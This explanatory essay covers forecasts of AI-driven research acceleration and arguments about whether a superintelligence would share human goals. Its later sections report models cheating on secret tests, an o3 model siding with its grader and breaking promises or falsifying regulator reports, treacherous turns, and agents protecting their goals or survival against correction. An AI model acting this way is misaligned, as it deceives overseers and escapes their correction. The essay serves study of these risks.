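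Economists often use this formula:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of research, K is compute and L is labor. All three start at 1, and the halves give labor and compute equal weight. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means an elasticity below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through the case where ρ is −0.2, which makes the elasticity about 0.83. As labor grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks to zero and only the ½ for compute remains in the brackets. The power outside the brackets is 1/−0.2, or −5, so the speed of research approaches (½)^−5 = 2^5 = 32.

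| Labor, with compute fixed | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 32 |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. An estimate for US manufacturing gives a ceiling of about 6. Near the ceiling, research effort could barely grow while ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow.

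Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. The estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers think faster or become more intelligent. More efficient AI software would also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

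A critic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that these need more compute as the models grow. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world's compute could support has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is Forethought's strongest reply, although the number of researchers also grew greatly over the same period, which could have hidden a slowdown. Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would do little to limit progress until labor had grown by several factors of ten.

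Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute can easily replace labor, while a small increase would suggest that it can't.

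In the baseline analysis, the estimated elasticity is 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose by about 2.6% when the price of compute fell by 1% relative to wages. The alternative analysis counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. If those models become ten times as large, the same research compute is enough for only a tenth as many experiments. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

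The two results contradict each other. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is that r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction would not affect their results if it were constant, but this assumption also fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, which the alternative analysis depends on. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

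### Gains that depend on scale and data

Compute may matter even if experiments need little of it, because some inventions show their full benefit only in large models. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, discusses a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If the trend held up to 10^23 operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

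Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore have come from using a few old ideas in ever larger models. If so, software progress would slow when compute stopped growing, and existing estimates of r are too high. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and the rest is extrapolated across a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. The post also suggests that software efficiency has been rising about tenfold a year, not threefold as some earlier work assumed, which would raise estimates of r. Better training data might also improve models without more compute.

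The author leans toward strong compute bottlenecks, but gives about a 15% chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year. Forethought, which argues that the bottlenecks are weaker, puts the chance of a very similar outcome at 10–40%. Their estimates for an extreme explosion are much closer than one would expect from their arguments.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved this problem by having models attempt tasks and learn from whether they succeed. The same method suits much of AI research, where a system can make a change and quickly measure the result. In biology, a result may take months of laboratory work. A data shortage therefore seems more likely to limit an explosion to fields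 where results come quickly than to prevent one.

### Tasks that only people can do

If AI could do nine-tenths of a research project instantly, but people still needed as long as ever for the rest, the project would take a tenth of the time, and no further improvement in the AI would shorten it. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms, which can't run faster than their slowest part allows. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then stalls on the others.

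Tadepalli's separate returns for efficiency and capability show how fast the share of work left to people would have to shrink. When the level of AI technology, A, rises by 1%, AI does η% more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. The two conditions for lasting acceleration are then:

- **Efficiency:** λη/β is above 1.
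- **Capability:** λμ/((1 − σ)β) is above 1.

As before, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. It is assumed to be below 1, so more of one task only partly makes up for too little of another.

Efficiency can't replace capability, because the tasks left to people limit total research output. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. At that value, if people were needed for half of the tasks, unlimited AI labor could raise output to at most about 6 times what the staff could produce alone. If they were needed for a tenth of the tasks, the maximum would be about 370 times. It would be far more than tenfold because the staff would concentrate on the remaining tasks while AI did the others in enormous quantities. But if the human share stopped shrinking, the maximum would stop rising and progress would slow. Capability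 can't replace efficiency either, because learning new tasks adds no AI researchers, and a fixed workforce can't maintain the pace of progress as ideas get harder to find.

Tadepalli estimates both values from recent trends. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From how long METR's test tasks take people, he calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. He attributes 46% of the growth in the time horizon to software and the rest to compute. His estimate for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

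Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The capability and efficiency conditions both held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

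The biggest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, none exploded, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this growth. The highest, based on the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance, is about 3.2-fold a year and would give 1.36 for the efficiency condition by itself. The lowest includes only training improvements that work equally well at any scale. It is 2.6-fold over eleven years, which would give about 0.1. Whether the efficiency condition holds could therefore depend on how scale-dependent inventions are counted, although the lowest estimate concerns the cost of training AI models and the simulation model depends on the cost of running them.

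Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so it may make an explosion look too easy. It may also make one look too hard, because it counts superhuman judgment about which research to pursue only as extra efficiency on that task. The model never allows AI to take over every task. If AI did, the capability condition would no longer matter, and acceleration would depend only on the efficiency condition, which Tadepalli's central estimate barely meets.

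## What has been measured at AI companies

The estimates of r come mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, so researchers can look for the loop in the companies' own records. The evidence so far suggests that AI has sped up progress at one leading company, perhaps by a lot, but it is much less clear whether progress will keep accelerating.

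### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the nonprofit METR released on November 5. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to test them.

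METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier pace, and its team was not unanimous.

The public part of the case that AI progress has sped up relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, scores rose at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test tasks are, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

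The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Results from unreleased models make a lasting change in the pace of AI progress look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with no other change of pace, could explain the results from public models alone. METR also included models that only Anthropic's employees had used, and these continued the faster trend. A self-sustaining loop should produce a lasting change rather than a single jump, which could come from one good idea.

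Anthropic's own estimate was only slightly lower. In August, Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had said in a public document that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under twice as fast in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

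### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

AI progress can accelerate without a self-improvement loop, because a new kind of model can raise the pace even if people invented it without help from AI. Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

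METR therefore considered other explanations, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. In interviews, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

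Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The figure is an informed guess by people who saw much more than the public can. Even if it is right, it mostly measures AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

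### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that each line of code was as good as before (Kwa, 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

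By Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Patel (2026) cites this in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. The increase shows that delegation is growing quickly, but a company can delegate a quarter of its work without getting better results.

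OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely much more on AI. According to Patel, the heaviest 10% of users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Like Anthropic's figure for delegated work, this measures how much researchers use AI, not how much faster the models improve as a result.

### Tests of research ability

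Tests of AI models measure their abilities more directly than company-wide figures, which also reflect hiring, compute and management. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon METR measures for AI models is doubling about every 110 days, compared with every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

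The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report from MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but they can't do the same for choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

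### Why a speed-up is not yet an explosion

If the pace of AI progress doubled once and then held steady, five years would bring ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubled again at the start of each following year, the same five years would bring 62 years' worth. METR's figure of 1.9 is the ratio of the average rate after October 2025 to the average rate before it, so it fits either path.

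The figure also understates how much AI is helping researchers. Linch (2026) argues by analogy in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time, because they also needed uranium and plutonium, which took years to produce.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large the effect on researchers must be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment. The calculation has three steps:

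1. **Software has to improve more than twice as fast.** Capability depends on training compute and on how well software uses it, and AI research speeds up only the software. If the two had contributed equally to past growth, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. **Research labor has to rise even more.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and compute matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labor, so software progress two to three times as fast requires about 4 to 9 times as much labor.
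3. **The easy ideas run out sooner.** Faster progress uses them up faster, so after several months researchers need still more help to keep going at the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that they now need about 10 times as much labor.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra notes the match, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, as METR found with all developers' models, the first two steps give only about 3 times as much labor.

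Cotra's third step also shows why a large speed-up might not last. If AI made every researcher 10 times faster and then stopped improving, progress would jump and then slow again as ideas got harder to find. To keep progress at even twice the old rate, AI would have to help more every year, and an explosion would require that help to grow faster still.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asks what the assessment implies about a loop with fixed compute. He was most surprised by how much research labor about two years' worth of model progress on the index seems to have added. Factors other than AI also seem to have made progress easier in late 2025, which is some evidence that each unit of research effort produces more progress than he had thought.

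The assessment provides much less evidence on whether labor can replace compute. Progress sped up although growth in training compute did not, which counts against the view that extra researchers barely help without extra compute. But Davidson thinks it more plausible that fixed compute would limit the pace to several times today's, and a doubling is too small to test that. Anthropic's compute was also still growing. METR foresaw no significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several of them. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but thinks it "could still go either way".

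### What forecasters conclude

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, made a much larger change to its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, none of them gave more than a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

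The main reason for the change is METR's assessment. The group calculates that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly what one gets by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2^0.8 is about 1.74). Its most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. The group then used several methods to estimate when AI could replace the best human researchers:

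| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

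These dates are close together but not independent, because most of the methods use the same recent data from Anthropic. The earliest date comes from a model that had given the current speed-up a very low probability, which is some reason to doubt its predictions about the next year. The model predicted a later date when the group also required it to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, reached a similar view. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he now expects it by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where AI went in two years from struggling with high school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask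 powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works and can find out by trying it.

Models' poor results on METR's judgment tasks in 2026 are a problem for this argument. An AI company has to choose which training methods are worth trying, and models that can't design a useful evaluation may not choose well. Checking a proof can also be much cheaper than training a model, so AI companies can't test AI research ideas as freely as mathematical ones. But progress in mathematics was so fast that these results may not be a good guide to 2027.

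The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts that even fully automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that progress takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues imply a much smaller gap, less than a factor of two.

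Naam wrote in September 2026, before METR released its assessment, and argued in part that there were no signs of acceleration. That claim is now hard to defend for Anthropic, but his argument about rising costs still stands, since Cotra's calculation relies on the same effect. The next year or two should help settle the disagreement. If Anthropic's models keep getting much better at research but its progress stays at about twice the old pace, Naam's estimate will look more plausible. If progress reaches four or five times the old pace without faster growth in compute, it will be hard to argue that the loop is as weak as he estimated.

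## Why a superintelligence might not share human goals

If AI research does lead to a superintelligence, its effect on humanity will depend heavily on its goals. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, even an extremely intelligent system could want almost anything, so we can't assume that a superintelligence would be kind.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's claim is that an agent's intelligence puts very few limits on what it could ultimately want. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

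The thesis is only about what is possible, so it would still be true if 99% of the superintelligences people might build turned out to be kind. It also doesn't imply that developers who knew how to build a superintelligence could easily give it a goal of their choice.

The main argument for the thesis is that knowing facts is different from wanting outcomes. A doctor and a poisoner may know the same things about arsenic but want different outcomes, and no further fact about arsenic would turn one into the other. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, a system could learn everything about human suffering and be no closer to wanting to prevent it.

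Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, motivate people by themselves. An agent might still have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

### Whether reason leads to morality

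Chalmers contrasts Hume with Immanuel Kant, who thought a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion". Developers would have less control over later systems, which might reject their predecessors' values as irrational. But the new values might be better than any the developers would have chosen.

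Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three conditions that must hold for intelligence alone to lead a superintelligence to act morally. There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and knowing them must compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. The last seems especially doubtful, since plenty of people believe that eating meat is wrong but still eat it.

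Even if all three conditions hold, the moral truth might not favor people. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* that supposes only pleasure matters. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best design for that, so everyone would die.

Bostrom answers the Kantian objection by saying that his thesis concerns intelligence, not rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly around it. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truth and still plan better than any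 human.

Chalmers leans toward Hume's view but is not certain. He accepts that engineers could build a system whose values are independent of its reasoning. He doubts that all AI systems will be like this, and he is not sure that people are.

### One notion of intelligence or two

If intelligence just means skill at finding means to ends, the orthogonality thesis is close to true by definition. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis in that sense, but argue that a system with only this skill would not become the uncontrollable superintelligence described in the argument for existential risk. A chess program is excellent at planning but harmless, because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous in the way Omohundro described, it would have to consider facts outside the game, for instance that it can't win if someone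 switches it off. Müller and Cannon call this wider ability general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on goals and change them.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. On the usual account, this system could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the first conclusion and rule out the second. In their view, the argument for extinction relies on general intelligence to explain how the machine becomes powerful, but only on planning skill to explain how it could keep any goal.

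Häggström replies that the system could consider both thoughts but would reject the one about more important things. It needs a standard to judge whether one goal is better than another, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the goal it already has. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be its current one. In an odd exception, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the machine switched to protecting ecosystems, and offer to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The machine would then switch because that would lead to more paperclips. Since all of this is reasoning about means and ends, Häggström concludes that the argument needs only one notion of intelligence.

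He admits that his reply is partly circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what is in dispute. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point to history instead. Some people have threatened large parts of humanity, and their general intelligence did not lead them to reconsider. This shows that general intelligence and terrible goals can go together.

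Reflection might still change an agent's goals. People who give up an ambition after thinking it over usually do so because they also care about something else, such as their families. An agent with a single goal would have nothing to weigh against it. But training on a wide variety of tasks might well produce a system with many goals, which could change a good deal on reflection. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore applies more strongly to such a system than to a paperclip maximizer, although the result of its reflection would depend on the goals it started with.

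### From possible goals to likely ones

The orthogonality thesis is probably true, but the argument for extinction also needs a claim about which goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI defend the modest thesis and then rely on a much stronger one. Bales and colleagues, crediting the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, make the related point that safety depends on the goals future systems have. Human intentions, training data and training methods will constrain those goals, so they will not be a random draw from all possible goals.

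Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI that only wants to count grains of sand than one with human-like values. That was plausible if programmers were going to write the goals themselves, since counting sand is much easier to code than kindness. But developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and an AI with such a simple goal is no longer the obvious result.

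Much of the worry about likely goals now concerns *reinforcement learning*. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong:

- **Reward misspecification:** the developers reward the wrong thing. One team wanted a system to win a boat race in a video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The system learned to steer in circles, which let it collect points indefinitely.
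- **Goal misgeneralization:** the system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in the situations it was trained in. Researchers trained a system to collect apples and avoid monsters in a virtual world. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it from attack. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it went on collecting shields, although this was now a waste of effort.

A better scoring rule would have fixed the boat but not the shield collector.

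MIRI considers it the more fundamental problem that developers can't reliably give a system any particular goal, even a badly chosen one. Training can only score a system's behavior, and many different sets of goals would produce the same behavior during training. Developers can't choose which set the system acquires or check which one it has. MIRI expects the system to end up with unpredictable stand-ins for the intended goal. Once the system was intelligent enough to find new ways of satisfying these stand-ins, doing so would no longer serve the intended goal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human tastes in food, which evolved because they led people to nourishment but can now be satisfied by food that isn't nourishing.

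MIRI also compares training an AI to training a tiger. A tiger trained not to eat its trainer has only learned that certain actions lead to the whip, and does not care about his life. It may still attack if he forgets to feed it, and a more intelligent tiger would realize that the whip is no threat once he is dead.

The tiger comparison is weaker than it looks, because the tiger was hungry before anyone trained it. A language model has no appetites before training, so whatever it wants must come from the training itself. The comparison with evolution avoids this problem, but AI developers can watch for signs of bad goals and correct them, which nobody did for human ancestors. MIRI's answer, which is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, is that developers can't test what a superintelligence would do with a real chance of taking over, because it would know whether the chance was real. Its behavior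 in tests would therefore reveal little about how it would use real power.

MIRI's argument is a good reason to expect a superintelligence's goals to differ from the intended ones, but a much weaker basis for estimating how much they will differ.

### Small errors and catastrophic ones

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, builds an objection on this gap. He accepts that AI systems may end up misaligned to some degree without anyone noticing. But a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned too, and it would threaten nobody. To be willing to disempower humanity, a system would need a much more serious fault. Thorstad describes two:

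- **Catastrophic underweighting:** the system cares far too little about whether people lose control of their future.
- **Rapid swamping:** the system values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm to people. If it counted humanity's disempowerment as a loss of a billion points and each paperclip as a gain of one, then two billion paperclips would be enough.

Thorstad finds that no known case of misgeneralization comes close to this, and that many involve very simple systems. He expects more capable systems to do better, partly because training in a wider range of situations leaves fewer ways to misgeneralize. He also argues that language models understand morality and instructions well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave every living person tumors to test drugs.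 Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this. It refused, and replied that its goal would be to save lives, not to cause unnecessary harm.

If a system understands what people mean and wants to do it, nobody has to write down human values in perfect detail. This is a strong answer to the old fear of a machine that takes its instructions too literally. But a system can understand a value without being motivated by it, just as a con artist has to understand honesty very well. GPT-4o's answer is what one would expect from a model that cares about people, but also from one that has learned which answers people approve of. As MIRI puts it, an AI can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without having human values.

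More recent models have done things that they very probably understood to be unwanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about a task's secret tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Such a capable model almost certainly knew what secret tests are for. Thorstad had suggested that moral understanding makes language models much less prone to exploit badly specified goals. That may be true on average, but moral understanding clearly doesn't always prevent such exploits.

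The green tea example, in which one value has a slightly wrong weight, also makes misalignment look safer than it may be. A missing value is a larger error and might be just as hard to notice. Chalmers considers a superintelligence that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He would not expect people to survive it in the long run, but it could treat them very well while it still needed their help with its research.

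Moral understanding is still useful, because a system that already has an accurate idea of kindness is probably easier to train to be kind than one that has to learn the idea from scratch. Whether training uses this advantage depends on what it actually rewards.

### Models that side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tested one way that training could go wrong. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* often scores the model's answers. A model might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, even when its users or developers want something else. This behavior, which the researchers call *reward-seeking*, is hard to detect because a reward-seeker acts the same as a model with the intended goals whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

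To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was reward-seeking, and the size of the difference between the copies showed how strongly it sought reward.

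The test is more convincing because the documents never depicted an AI following anyone's preferences, so the models had no behavior to imitate. The grader also always disagreed with someone else. This matters because a model that had learned only that the grader liked a certain style might have used that style after inferring that users liked it too.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which on average leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

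They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The models' preferences changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

Code style is harmless, so the researchers also ran a version about honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and later choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

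| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It started keeping its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

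These results support MIRI's claim that training can produce motives that developers did not intend and that ordinary tests would miss. They also weaken Thorstad's argument that broader training leaves less room for error. Broader training should correct the shield collector, because developers can add worlds without monsters, where picking up shields earns nothing. But for a reward-seeker, they can't add a task in which satisfying the grader earns nothing, because the grader's score is the reward. If they improve the grader, the reward-seeker will do whatever the improved grader rewards.

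In another respect, the results count against MIRI, which expects training to produce unpredictable goals. Pleasing the grader is about the most predictable unintended goal possible, and developers have a better chance of finding a problem they can predict. The evidence is also limited to one training run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and breaking a promise in order to finish some code is very far from being willing to disempower humanity.

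The experiment doesn't show what o3's final goals are, if it has any. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want something else and please the grader only as a means, for example to keep its developers from changing its goals. The two kinds of model would look the same as long as a grader had power over them. If they had enough power of their own, the first might try to seize control of the scoring process. The second would have no reason to keep pleasing the grader, and its earlier good behavior would have revealed almost nothing about what it would do next.

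## Why different goals could lead to the same means

A model that seeks its grader's approval only to keep developers from changing its goals is treating approval as an instrumental goal. Models with very different final goals could all have this reason to seek approval, so some of their behavior would be predictable even if nobody knew their final goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis builds on the same idea. It holds that some means would make an agent more likely to succeed for many possible final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Most of the dispute is about whether the usefulness of these means implies that many agents are likely to pursue them.

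### Five useful means

Bostrom lists five means of this kind: survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Survival is useful because most goals lie at least partly in the future, and an agent that still exists can keep working toward them. The agent need not value its life for its own sake. A program that can copy itself may not mind losing any one copy, as long as something with the same goals survives. For software, Bostrom therefore considers keeping one's goals more fundamental than survival.

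An agent has reason to keep its goals because it judges any proposed change by the goals it has now, as Häggström argued about the paperclip machine. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to want to burn them. It then works against everything it used to want, so its original goals gave it good reason not to listen. But an agent sometimes has reason to change its goals. It might make itself want revenge on anyone who harms it, even when revenge would leave it much worse off, and let others see this so that they leave it alone. It might also delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter. People don't always protect their goals either. Bostrom notes that someone who doesn't much like children may still decide to have a child, expecting to come to value it for its own sake.

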